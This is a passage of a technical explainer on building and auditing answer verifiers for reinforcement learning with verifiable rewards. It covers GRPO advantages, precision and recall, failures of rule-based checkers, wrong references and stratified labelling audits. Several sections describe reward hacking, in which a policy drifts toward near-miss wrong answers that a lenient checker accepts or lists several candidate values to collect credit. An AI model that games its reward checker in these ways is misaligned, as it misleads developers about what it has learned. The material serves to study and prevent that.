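# Designing calibrated model-based answer verifiers for reinforcement learning

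## What an answer verifier does in reinforcement learning

An answer verifier is a program or language model that checks whether an answer matches a stored correct one, called the reference answer. Developers use verifiers both to grade language models on benchmarks and to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a reward function assigns each output a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. When that number comes from an automatic check of the answer, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credits *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, with popularizing the approach.

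The method suits problems that end in a short answer, such as a number or a formula. Once the reference answers exist, no one has to label anything else, and checking an answer takes few resources. But the verifier's judgments are then the training algorithm's only information about which answers are right, and some of those judgments are wrong.

Two terms recur in this literature. The model in training is the policy, and a response sampled from it during training is a rollout.

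### One problem through one training step

Suppose a problem asks for the probability of exactly one head in two tosses of a fair coin, and the reference answer is 1/2. The training system samples eight responses from the policy, each with its own working and final answer. The prompt tells the policy to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it. If the eight boxes hold 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0.5, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/3, a verifier that compares the text character by character accepts the first three, which get a reward of 1, and rejects the other five, which get 0.

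Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns these rewards into a training signal by comparing each response with the others for the same problem. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the group's average. The advantage of response *i* in a group of *G* is

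$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the reward of that response, 1 or 0, and μ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of all the rewards in the group. In the coin example the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each accepted response gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The algorithm then makes the accepted responses more probable and the rejected ones less so. It applies the same advantage to every token, or word fragment, of a response. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model on 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens in the early part of training, so a single verdict could bear on tens of thousands of tokens. Faulty working that happens to end in 1/2 earns +1.29 like the rest.

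The response that ended in 0.5 was right. If the verifier had accepted it, four of the eight responses would have passed, and the advantages would have been +1 for every correct response and −1 for every wrong one. Because the verifier rejected it, its advantage is −0.77, and the update pushes the policy away from a correct solution. The update also pushes harder towards the three responses that wrote 1/2 and less hard against the four that were wrong, because each verdict affects the mean and standard deviation used to compute every advantage in the group.

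If the verifier accepts *k* of *G* responses, the formula reduces to √((*G* − *k*)/*k*) for an accepted response and −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)) for a rejected one. In a group of eight, an accepted response gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one accepted and +0.38 if seven are accepted. A mistaken acceptance therefore has the largest effect on hard problems, where it may be the only acceptance in the group. When the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no learning signal in that step.

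Some implementations subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.625 and −0.375 in the coin example. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes this in a variant called Dr. GRPO, and *P1* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a Shanghai AI Laboratory report on models for physics Olympiad problems, does the same. Since physics problems often ask for several results, *P1* also averages the verdicts over the parts, so a response with two of three parts right earns 2/3. In all these versions, the verdicts alone determine which responses the update favours.

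### Kinds of verifier

A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer, standardizes its notation and applies fixed tests. The crudest test, the character comparison above, fails to match 1/2 with 0.5. A numeric test converts both to decimals and accepts them as equal. For formulas, a computer algebra system can check whether two expressions simplify to the same expression. The rule-based verifier in P1 combined one such library, SymPy, with heuristics from the open-source checker math-verify. Rules are fast and predictable, but someone has to anticipate each form of equivalence and write a rule for it.

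A model-based verifier is a language model that receives the policy's answer and the reference, usually with the problem as well, and judges whether they match. It needs no explicit rule for decimals and fractions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) distinguishes two designs. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so it might convert 1/2 to 0.5 and then accept the answer. A discriminative verifier outputs the verdict directly. Written reasoning can help when showing that two answers are equivalent takes substantial algebra, but it takes longer to produce. Huang and colleagues also argue that it gives adversarial or merely odd answers more opportunity to disrupt the verifier's reasoning. Developers can prompt a general-purpose model to act as either kind of verifier or fine-tune a model for the task.

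A hybrid verifier runs the rules first and uses the model only to check answers that the rules reject. In the coin example, the rules accept the three answers written 1/2, and the model checks the other five and should accept only 0.5. Because the model can overturn the rules' rejections but not their acceptances, a hybrid never wrongly rejects more answers than its rules alone would, and never wrongly accepts fewer. Running the rules first also saves computation. When Huang and colleagues added a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a rule-based verifier in this way, training took 25.7% longer.

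All of these verifiers compare an answer with a reference. A preference reward model has no reference and scores a response by how much people would like it. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, but kept using rules to score mathematics. Judges that score a response against a list of criteria, as in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), also don't need a correct final answer to compare with. Their errors include badly chosen criteria as well as wrong verdicts.

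### Four outcomes and four rates

An answer is either correct or wrong, and the verifier either accepts or rejects it. The table shows the four combinations, with invented counts for 1,000 rollouts, of which 400 are correct.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | True positive (360) | False negative (40) |
| Answer is wrong | False positive (30) | True negative (570) |

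Four rates follow from it:

- The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts: 30 of 600, or 5%.
- The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects: 40 of 400, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct: 360 of 390, or 92%.
- Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts: 360 of 400, or 90%.

Recall is one minus the false-negative rate. Precision can't be calculated from the false-positive rate alone, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of the policy's answers that are correct. If the policy gets only 100 of 1,000 answers right on a harder set of problems, the same verifier will accept 90 correct answers and 45 wrong ones. Its precision drops to 67%, although both error rates are unchanged.

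The character-matching verifier in the coin example had perfect precision because all three answers it accepted were correct. Its recall was 75% because it rejected one of the four correct answers.

### The design problem

Real rule-based verifiers also reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested three popular ones on mathematics answers and found precision above 99% but an average recall of only 86%, so about one correct answer in seven was marked wrong. A language model can recognize many of those correct answers, but it also accepts some wrong ones.

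Chen and colleagues ran into this trade-off in November 2025, when adding a model-based verifier to the reward made their policy worse on validation problems, and they trained P1 with rules alone. They still called for better model-based verifiers, "calibrated" ones that are harder to fool and keep "both correctness and coverage" while reinforcement learning changes the policy. Correctness here is precision and coverage is recall, and they recommend securing high precision before trying to extend recall. By "calibrated" they seem to mean that the verifier's boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers should be stable and reliable. This is looser than the statistical sense, in which stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

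A developer could avoid the problem by staying with rules. *P1-VL* (2026), the follow-up that extends the physics models to diagrams, says it does this to mitigate reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while the quality that the developers want stalls or falls. Both projects got good results with rules, but they also selected problems that suited rules. The P1 team discarded tasks that asked for proofs, explanations or drawings, and items on which no two of three models extracted the same reference answer. Together with other checks, these filters cut the set from 6,516 problems to 5,065.

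A less visible loss can occur at the next filter. *P1-VL* sampled 72 responses per problem, marked them with the rule-based verifier alone, and treated problems with no accepted response as either very hard or malformed. A problem would be treated the same way if the rules never recognised its correct answers. The repair step then used a stronger model to check the question and its image for completeness and ambiguity, which would not necessarily reveal a fault in the rules. Low recall can therefore affect which problems the policy trains on, as well as the reward it gets for them.

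*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares policies trained with rule-based and model-based verifiers, and concludes that a strong model-based verifier becomes highly important as the data become harder to verify. Good rules may be enough for integer answers to competition questions. The main reason to build a better model-based verifier is that many problems have answers, such as expressions, that people can write correctly in many ways.

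### Why training is a harder test than scoring

When a developer uses a verifier to score a finished model, the verdicts cannot change the model's answers. A verifier that rejects a tenth of the correct answers lowers the score by about a tenth of its value. The developer can check a sample by hand, estimate the error and correct the score.

During training, the verifier's verdicts change the answers the model produces. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts usually gets a positive advantage, so the update makes similar answers more likely, and the next batch contains more of them for the verifier to accept. An error that affects few answers at the start can come to affect most of them.

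Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed this under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums of decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which can be checked exactly, and deliberately introduced errors into the check. In one condition, the verifier also accepted wrong answers whose relative error fell below a fixed threshold. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. The verifier had not changed, but the policy had shifted until almost all of its wrong answers were near misses that the verifier accepted. Almost every rollout then earned a reward of 1, so the reward differences within each group disappeared, and so did the advantages. Accuracy stalled below the level that the same models reached with an exact check.

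The false-positive rate thus depends on both the verifier and the answers it receives. Egashira and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the question or the response, from random errors, which occur with a fixed probability on correct or wrong answers. A policy cannot learn to trigger random errors, so their rate stays constant throughout training. Language models used as verifiers tend to make systematic errors.

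Error rates can also change without exploitation. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based verifier's recall falls as the models writing the answers become more capable, partly because those models solve complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They note that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs. They suspect that these rates understate how many exploitable false positives a policy will find in training, but say nobody has measured this directly yet.

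Evidence from neighbouring fields supports this. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, warns that a verifier can match human judgments on ordinary rollouts and still fail on the ones that training drives the policy toward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges marked medical responses against written criteria. A policy trained with a weak judge reached its best score on an independent health benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, the policy was still improving at the last checkpoint.

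## Defining a correct answer, and what rule-based checkers miss

Identifying false positives and false negatives requires a definition of a correct answer, and a reference answer alone does not provide one. If the reference is 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m, a developer still has to decide whether 600 nm, 0.61 µm or a bare 0.6 should pass. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, call correctness "a versioned verifier contract, not an answer string". They recommend that anyone claiming a dataset's answers are correct should report the extraction program, the verifier version, the filtering rule and the known failure modes.

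A developer needs this contract before training a model-based verifier, because people or stronger models will label its training examples. If one labeller accepts 0.61 µm and another rejects it, the verifier learns an inconsistent boundary between correct and incorrect answers, and nobody can tell which of its verdicts are wrong.

### What the rule has to settle

Rule-based checkers can reject a correct answer because its units differ from the reference's. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, in *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset*, collected 8,284 textbook problems and found that existing checkers mishandled unit conversion and approximation. One checker rejected 600 nm when the reference was 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m. Huang and colleagues give a similar case from trigonometry, where the rules rejected 45° when the reference was π/4. The contract should list the conversions the verifier must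 perform and explain how to read a number without a unit.

The contract also needs a rule for precision. Zheng and colleagues produced test answers by prompting a model to rewrite correct ones. The example in their prompt is a gas pressure of 10⁶/(2 ln 3), or about 455,120 Pa. The prompt's list of equivalent forms includes 455.1 with no unit, which is correct only if the reader assumes kilopascals, and 455199.4, which is off by 0.02%. A contract could reasonably accept or reject either.

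Tolerances are harder to set when the answer contains variables. In another of their problems the reference is

$$\frac{10^6}{2\ln 3}\cdot\frac{-1000\alpha - 0.946}{\omega}$$

with the constant rounded here. The model answered −4.557 × 10⁸ α/ω, without the constant term, and Zheng and colleagues list the answer among those that their improved verifier now judges correctly, as a match. The two expressions agree to within 0.03% when α is 1. When α is 0.001, the reference is nearly twice the model's answer.

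For most formulas, an answer is correct if it has the same value as the reference answer. The rules that Huang and colleagues tested rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, although it equals the binomial coefficient C(n, 4) for every n. But if a question asks for a polynomial in factored form, the expanded polynomial doesn't answer it, even though the value is right. Unreduced fractions are a borderline case. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) includes them among the equivalent rewrites in an audit of four checkers but calls them non-equivalent elsewhere.

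For sets, the contract should normally ignore the order of the elements. It should treat x > 2 and (2, ∞) as the same answer but keep (2, ∞) distinct from [2, ∞), which includes the endpoint. For multiple-choice questions, it also needs to specify whether a response can give the option's value instead of its letter. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the reference is option C, 10⁹ Hz, and the model wrote 1,000,000 kHz. The human annotator accepted this answer, but the fine-tuned verifier rejected it.

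A rule-based checker can also fail to match equivalent answers when they use symbols that the question never defined. One question in the PHYSICS dataset asks for the magnetic moment of a ring of current lying in the xy-plane. The reference answer uses **e**_z and a model's answer uses **k̂**, both common names for the unit vector along the z-axis. A computer algebra system treats them as unrelated variables. The simplest fix is to specify the symbols in the question. Otherwise, the contract has to list the accepted synonyms.

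### A sample specification

One training example in P1, the physics project described earlier, comes from the 2023 Asian Physics Olympiad. A tank of water containing a tiny bubble is suddenly exposed to vacuum, and students must estimate the bubble's terminal growth speed and the time it takes to reach it. The stored answers are 1.24 m/s and 0.1 µs. The worked solution divides the speed by an initial acceleration of about 10⁷ m/s² to get the time, which is 0.124 µs before rounding. A checker with a 1% tolerance would therefore reject the answer of a student who did the same division but rounded less.

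A specification for this question could read as follows. The tolerances are illustrative.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Answers required | Two, in order: terminal speed, then time |
| Reference values | 1.24 m/s and 0.12 µs |
| Tolerance | Speed within 2%; time between 0.06 and 0.25 µs, because the question asks for an estimate |
| Units | Convert any unit of the right dimension; read a bare number as m/s or µs, which the question must name; reject a unit of the wrong dimension |
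| Form | Accept decimals, fractions, scientific notation and unevaluated numerical expressions |
| Symbols | Reject an answer that contains a symbol the question does not define |
| Alternatives | Reject a part that offers more than one value |
| Missing part | Mark that part wrong and still check the other |

The last two rows matter more in training than in an exam, because without them a policy could learn to list several candidate values and get credit if any one of them is correct.

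### P1's answer format and partial credit

Chen and colleagues avoided some of these decisions by restricting the format. In P1's prompt, they tell the policy to put each final answer in its own box, in the order the question asks for them, without units. The dataset stores each problem's reference as a list of sub-answers, with the unit in a separate field. Its 5,065 problems have 6,911 answers in total. Each sub-answer gets a verdict of 1 or 0, and the reward is the mean of these verdicts. Chen and colleagues compare this to scoring a program by the share of test cases it passes.

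If the boxed answer omits units, the checker doesn't have to parse them, but the question must specify which unit to use. The bubble question, as printed in the P1 report, doesn't specify a unit for the time. A policy that worked in seconds would box 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and a purely numerical comparison with 0.1 would reject it. Omitting units can also hide a mistake, because a policy that wrongly calculates a speed of 1.24 km/s boxes the same number as one that gets the speed right.

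Partial credit helps most on hard problems. Suppose a question has three parts and the policy gets each one right 30% of the time, independently. Under an all-or-nothing reward, only 2.7% of responses earn anything, and a group of 16 has a 35% chance of containing at least one that does. If the reward is instead the mean score across the parts, about 66% of responses earn something, so almost every group contains differences in reward to learn from. Partial credit also reduces the effect of false negatives. If the verifier rejects 14% of correct sub-answers, a fully correct response earns the all-or-nothing reward only 64% of the time, but its average reward under the mean is 0.86.

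The policy may collect reward from easy parts without learning the hard one. In a group with an average reward of 0.2, a response that gets one of three parts right scores above average, so the update reinforces all of it, including the working behind the two wrong parts. Because the parts have equal weight, a routine substitution counts as much as the main derivation. A lucky guess on a yes-or-no part also earns reward, even when everything else is wrong. And because the boxes are matched to the references by position, a response that omits its first box has every later answer compared with the wrong reference. Chen and colleagues do not compare the mean with an all-or-nothing reward, so how these effects balance in practice is unknown.

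### How a rule-based checker works, and where each step fails

A typical checker extracts the answer from the response, normalizes its notation, parses it into a mathematical object and compares that object with the reference. Xin's audit helps locate failures in this process by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. These rewrites are correct by construction, so any rejection is a false negative, and nobody has to label them. The audit also makes rewrites that do change the meaning, such as adding one to a number, so any acceptance is a false positive. In all, it collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers on 43 kinds of rewrite.

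Extraction usually means taking the contents of the last box in the response. It fails if the policy writes "The answer is 1/2" with no box, or puts an intermediate result in the last one. It also fails if the developer wrongly assumes that a checker performs this step. When answers were left in their boxes, three of the checkers accepted 75.1%, 8.0% and 0.0% of them. The one that accepted none is a string normalizer in the DeepSeekMath lineage, which needs other code to remove the box first. Xin treats such cases as undocumented differences in what the checkers are supposed to handle, not as defects.

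Normalization removes differences that carry no mathematical meaning, such as spaces and commands that only change the size of a fraction. Most of the failures in the audit occurred at this step. Hugging Face's Math-Verify accepted 1/2 written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. In its default configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of its failures. That share is inflated because half of all the equivalent rewrites were of this kind, but Math-Verify still failed on 37% of them, compared with about 3% of the others.

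Parsing turns the cleaned text into a fraction, set or expression that a program can manipulate. Some text crashes the parser, which leaves the answer unjudged. One of the four checkers was a cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numeric comparison, then symbolic simplification with SymPy. It returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, including all the sets and unreduced fractions, and judged the rest correctly. If the training code turns an exception into a reward of 0, the policy receives the same signal as it would for a rejection. Developers should still track the two separately, because fixing crashes requires a better parser, while fixing mistaken rejections requires a better comparison.

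Comparison fails in both directions. A symbolic test can run out of time on a long expression or miss an identity for which it has no rule. A numeric test can be too generous. The cascade accepts *a* for a reference *r* when

$$|a - r| \le 10^{-4}\,|r|$$

An off-by-one answer falls within this tolerance once *r* reaches 10,000. The cascade therefore rejected every off-by-one answer when *r* was below 10,000 and accepted every one when *r* was 10,000 or more. Its overall acceptance rate of 16% doesn't reveal this threshold. The tolerance would be sensible for a measured length, but on a counting problem it rewards wrong answers. Requiring exact equality whenever the reference is an exact integer fixes this, but the checker can do so only if the dataset records which answers are exact.

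The table gives the share of equivalent rewrites each checker accepted. Xin reports the middle column, which covers only the forms each checker is claimed to support. The right-hand column, recalculated from Xin's counts for each category, covers the same rewrites for all four checkers.

| Checker | Supported forms only | All 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
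| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 41.7% |

Checkers do vary as much as the range Gupta and Joshi cite as evidence, from 53.8% to 95.2%, but the string normalizer leads only because its test was narrower. Its score leaves out sets and unreduced fractions, which it isn't meant to handle. It rejected all 2,696 of them, and when they are counted, its score matches the cascade's. The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the rewrites, so readers learn little about the reward from the library's name without its settings.

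None of these percentages estimates recall during training, because a policy doesn't produce the rewrites in equal numbers. A full stop, for example, normally falls outside the box, so the extraction step discards it. The audit is more useful as a regression test. It runs on ordinary processors, and a developer can repeat it whenever the checker or one of its libraries changes.

### How many correct answers the rules reject in practice

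Huang and colleagues measured recall on model-written answers. They sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected responses from several models and had GPT-4o label each response. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.93). The table gives recall on answers from one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and adds a fifth dataset covering general science, including physics and finance.

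| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision was at least 98% on science, almost as high as on mathematics. The average recall of 86% quoted earlier matches the figures for the string matcher, whose recall was lowest on Skywork-OR1, at 78%. The other two checkers, which parse LaTeX, averaged 92% and 93% recall on mathematics. Without using a model, either one therefore recovers about half of the correct mathematics answers that the string matcher misses. On general science, even the best rule-based checker missed more than 40% of correct answers.

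Recall falls as the models writing the answers get stronger, so a checker that passes its tests at the start of training may do worse on the answers the policy learns to produce.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked for correct answers among responses that Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, had rejected. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and kept the 226,000 rejected responses that had a boxed answer. Two language models judged each one, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this test, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

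Their abstract describes this as over 38% of the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejected responses only. Of about a million responses, at most some 774,000 passed, so the chance that a correct answer goes unrewarded (the false-negative rate) is roughly 10%, or higher if many responses had no box. That is in line with the mathematics figures from Huang and colleagues. The 38.5% is the share of correct answers that a second-stage verifier, such as the small model Xu and colleagues later trained, would find among the responses passed to it.

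The most common cause of these failures in their data was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. Xin found mostly whitespace and punctuation. Much of the difference comes from Xin's use of mechanical rewrites, which rarely turn a formula into a sentence, while a model answering real problems often does. Some of the formatting failures can be fixed with a few lines of code, but a checker would need a great many rules to cover all the ways people can state an answer in words.

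Physics answers are even harder for rules to check. Zheng and colleagues scored the same models on physics problems with rules alone and with rules backed by a fine-tuned verifier. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.3% under the rules and 58.9% under the combination, while DeepSeek-R1 went from 27.6% to 55.3%, so adding the verifier reversed their ranking. If the combined verdicts are right, the rules accepted only 40% of o3's correct answers and half of DeepSeek-R1's. The verifier will have accepted some wrong answers, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

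### When the reference itself is wrong

A verifier compares an answer with the reference, so it can't correct errors in the reference. When the reference is wrong, the better the verifier is at matching, the more reliably it rejects the right answer and rewards a policy for reproducing the error. A model-based verifier that solved the problem itself might detect the error, but it would then be overriding the reference, and its own mistakes would enter the reward.

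Such errors can be common. Zheng and colleagues took 2,000 problems from UGPhysics, an undergraduate physics benchmark, and looked at the 789 that none of six models had answered correctly. On manual review, only 19% were valid. Another 53% had flawed questions, with missing conditions, truncated text or references to absent figures, and 28% had flawed answers. That is about 640 defective problems, nearly a third of the sample, not counting any among those that some model had solved. Zheng and colleagues report this to argue for the quality of their own dataset and give few details of the review, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

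Incomplete references cause a similar problem. If an equation has two roots and the reference lists only one, a verifier that requires an exact match rejects an answer that gives both.

Different screening methods catch different defects. P1 requires two of three models to extract the same reference answer, which catches copying errors but not mistakes in the written solution, because all three models read the same text. P1 also sampled 88 responses to each problem from another model and dropped any problem that model never solved. This removes many wrong references, but also some problems that are merely hard. If the UGPhysics review is a guide, about one in five of the discarded problems would have been sound. The filter doesn't remove a wrong reference that matches a common mistake, because the model will sometimes make that mistake and be marked correct.

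A complementary way to screen reference answers is to have several unrelated models solve each problem without seeing the reference, then flag problems where the models agree with each other but not with the reference. A person can then check the flagged problems against the source. The models' agreement doesn't justify replacing the reference automatically, because they may share a misconception.

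### Deciding whether rules are enough

Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where they have both high precision and high recall, and a hybrid verifier where effective rules are lacking. A project can best measure both precision and recall on its own training problems, using answers from the policy it is about to train.

Suppose the rules accept 4,000 of 10,000 rollouts. A labeller checks 200 accepted and 300 rejected answers against the written specification, and finds that all of the accepted ones and 15 of the rejected ones are correct. If 5% of all 6,000 rejected answers are correct, the rules missed 300, so the estimated recall is 4,000/4,300, or 93%. The 15 wrongly rejected answers are worth reading one by one. If ten were rejected because of stray punctuation or a missing unit conversion, a change to the rules will recover them with little risk of new false positives.

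The developer should then break recall down by answer type, because an average of 93% could mean that the rules reject a few correct answers of each type or that they reject every interval. If they reject every interval, the policy never gets a reward for a correct one. Measuring recall again on a stronger model's answers gives some warning of how recall may change as the policy improves.

No study has established how high a rule-based checker's recall must be before adding a model-based verifier stops being worthwhile, and that threshold depends on how many false positives the model would add. The better rule-based checkers miss one correct answer in twenty on MATH, which leaves little for a model to recover. They miss about half on the general science data, and a project with data like that needs either a model-based verifier or different problems.

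## Measuring correctness and coverage

An audit of a verifier should estimate its false-positive and false-negative rates, each with an uncertainty interval, on answers like those it will judge in training. Most of the work is choosing which answers to label, because labeling an answer costs much more than running the verifier on it.

### Sampling and labelling

The developer first samples rollouts from the policy that will enter training, using the training problems, prompt, temperature and length limit. The complete verifier, including the step that extracts the answer, then judges all of them. This requires only computation, so 10,000 rollouts is a reasonable number.

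Next, the developer sorts the rollouts into strata by verdict, difficulty and answer type. Crashes and missing verdicts need their own stratum. A simple measure of difficulty is how often the verifier accepts a problem's rollouts, but a problem will look hard if the verifier always rejects its correct answers. A stronger model's success rate has the same flaw if the same verifier grades its answers.

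People, or a stronger judge whose labels people have checked, then label a random sample from each stratum. The labelers should follow the written specification of a correct answer and should not see the verifier's verdict. Finally, the developer scales the results from each sample up to the full size of its stratum and adds them together.

Labelling only the accepted answers, which are the ones that earn reward, measures a verifier's precision but not its recall or false-positive rate. Those also depend on how many of the rejected answers are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and 392 of those are correct, for a precision of 98%. If 8 of the 600 rejected answers are correct, recall is also 98%, but if 208 are correct, recall is 65%.

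The table works through an invented audit with 1,000 labels, using two levels of difficulty and leaving out answer type.

| Stratum | Rollouts | Labelled | Labelled correct | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problems, accepted | 4,200 | 200 | 196 | 4,116 | 84 |
| Easier problems, rejected | 1,800 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 1,620 |
| Harder problems, accepted | 500 | 200 | 150 | 375 | 125 |
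| Harder problems, rejected | 3,500 | 400 | 12 | 105 | 3,395 |

The verifier rejected an estimated 285 of 4,776 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 6.0%. It accepted 209 of 5,224 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 4.0%. Without the reweighting, the same labels would give rates of 8.5% and 8.7%, both too high. The false-negative rate would rise because the audit labelled about 11% of the rejected answers but only 5% of the accepted answers to easier problems, which include most of the correct answers. The false-positive rate would rise because the audit labelled 40% of the accepted answers to harder problems, where many acceptances were mistakes.

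Recall is 96% on the easier problems but only 78% on the harder ones, a difference that the overall rates do not show.

### How precise the estimates are

If a stratum has *N* rollouts and a share *p* of its *n* labelled answers is correct, the standard error of its estimated number of correct answers is

$$N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the rejected answers to easier problems, this is 38, against an estimate of 180. Propagating these errors to the final rates gives 95% intervals of about 4.1% to 7.8% for the false-negative rate and 2.4% to 5.6% for the false-positive rate. Recall on the harder problems is much less certain, at 78% plus or minus 10 points, because it depends largely on 12 correct answers found among 400 rejected ones. Labeling more answers in that stratum would reduce this uncertainty most.

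When labellers find no errors, the error rate could still be above zero. If they find none in *n* labelled examples, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, so finding none in 300 examples rules out a rate above 1% at that confidence level.

These calculations assume that the labels are independent, but rollouts for the same problem tend to be misjudged together. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for the failures of rule-based checkers across eight rollouts. The correlation is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when a problem's rollouts either all fail or all pass. They note that the problem's difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

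With *m* labels per problem and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For eight labels and ρ = 0.53, the factor is 4.7, so 1,000 labels spread over 125 problems carry about as much information as 212 independent ones. Labeling one or two rollouts from each of many problems is better. The developer can account for the clustering when calculating confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole problems and recomputing the rates.

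### Precision depends on the base rate

For recall *R*, false-positive rate *F* and base rate *b*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

The table applies this to a verifier with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The last column shows how low the false-positive rate would have to be for 95% precision.

| Base rate | Precision | False-positive rate needed for 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
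| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 28% | 0.1% |

A verifier that scores very well on a balanced test set can therefore give mostly mistaken rewards on hard problems. If the policy samples 16 rollouts for a problem it solves 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that none of them is correct. Assuming the verifier's errors are independent, it will accept at least one wrong answer in 56% of those groups. So in about 40% of all groups, every reward goes to a wrong answer. Raising recall hardly helps, because even perfect recall would increase precision at a 2% base rate only from 28% to 29%.

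Labelling only the answers a verifier accepts reduces the number of labels needed to check a low false-positive rate. Among 10,000 rollouts with a 2% base rate of correct answers, a verifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would accept about 190 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so labelling those 200 would find nearly all its false positives. Confirming the same rate with randomly chosen wrong answers would take about 3,000 of them, with none mistakenly accepted.

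The same arithmetic applies to the model in a hybrid verifier, which receives only answers that the rules have rejected. Huang and colleagues tested models and a random-guessing baseline on mathematics answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The baseline's average precision was 17%, roughly the share of those answers that were correct. At that base rate, the verifier in the table would have a precision of about 80%. A developer should test the model on the answers that will reach it, and then measure the error rates of the whole hybrid.

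### Youden's J and what it hides

Youden's index combines the two error rates into one number that does not depend on the base rate:

$$J = 1 - F - (1 - R) = R - F$$

If accepted answers receive a reward of 1 and rejected answers receive 0, the average reward is *R* for correct answers and *F* for wrong ones, and *J* is the difference. *J* is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for an uninformative one, which accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. In the invented audit, *J* is 0.90. *J* matters in theories of how noisy rewards affect learning, but it is a poor basis for choosing a verifier because it leaves out three things.

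*J* doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. They also cite AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Their *J* values are fairly close, at 0.50 and 0.59. If 10% of answers were correct, however, precision would be 22% for the language-model verifier and 77% for AceMath-7B-RM. The measurements come from different studies that used different answers, so they illustrate the problem with *J* better than they rank the two models.

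*J* also averages over groups of answers on which the verifier's error rates may differ widely. For a verifier that worked without reference answers, Gupta and Joshi report a false-negative rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The policy would receive no reward for about half of its correct answers on the hardest problems, where correct answers are scarcest, and an average would not show this.

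Finally, *J* does not measure whether errors cluster within problems. Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and a problem has eight correct rollouts. If the rejections are independent, the chance that none of the eight earns a reward is about 3 in a million. If the verifier always accepts all of a problem's correct rollouts or rejects them all, the chance is 20%. An audit can detect this clustering by labelling several rollouts for each problem in a small subset.

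### Public test sets

Public test sets help a developer choose which verifiers to audit. The best-known ones differ in how their builders selected the answers, which affects what their scores mean.

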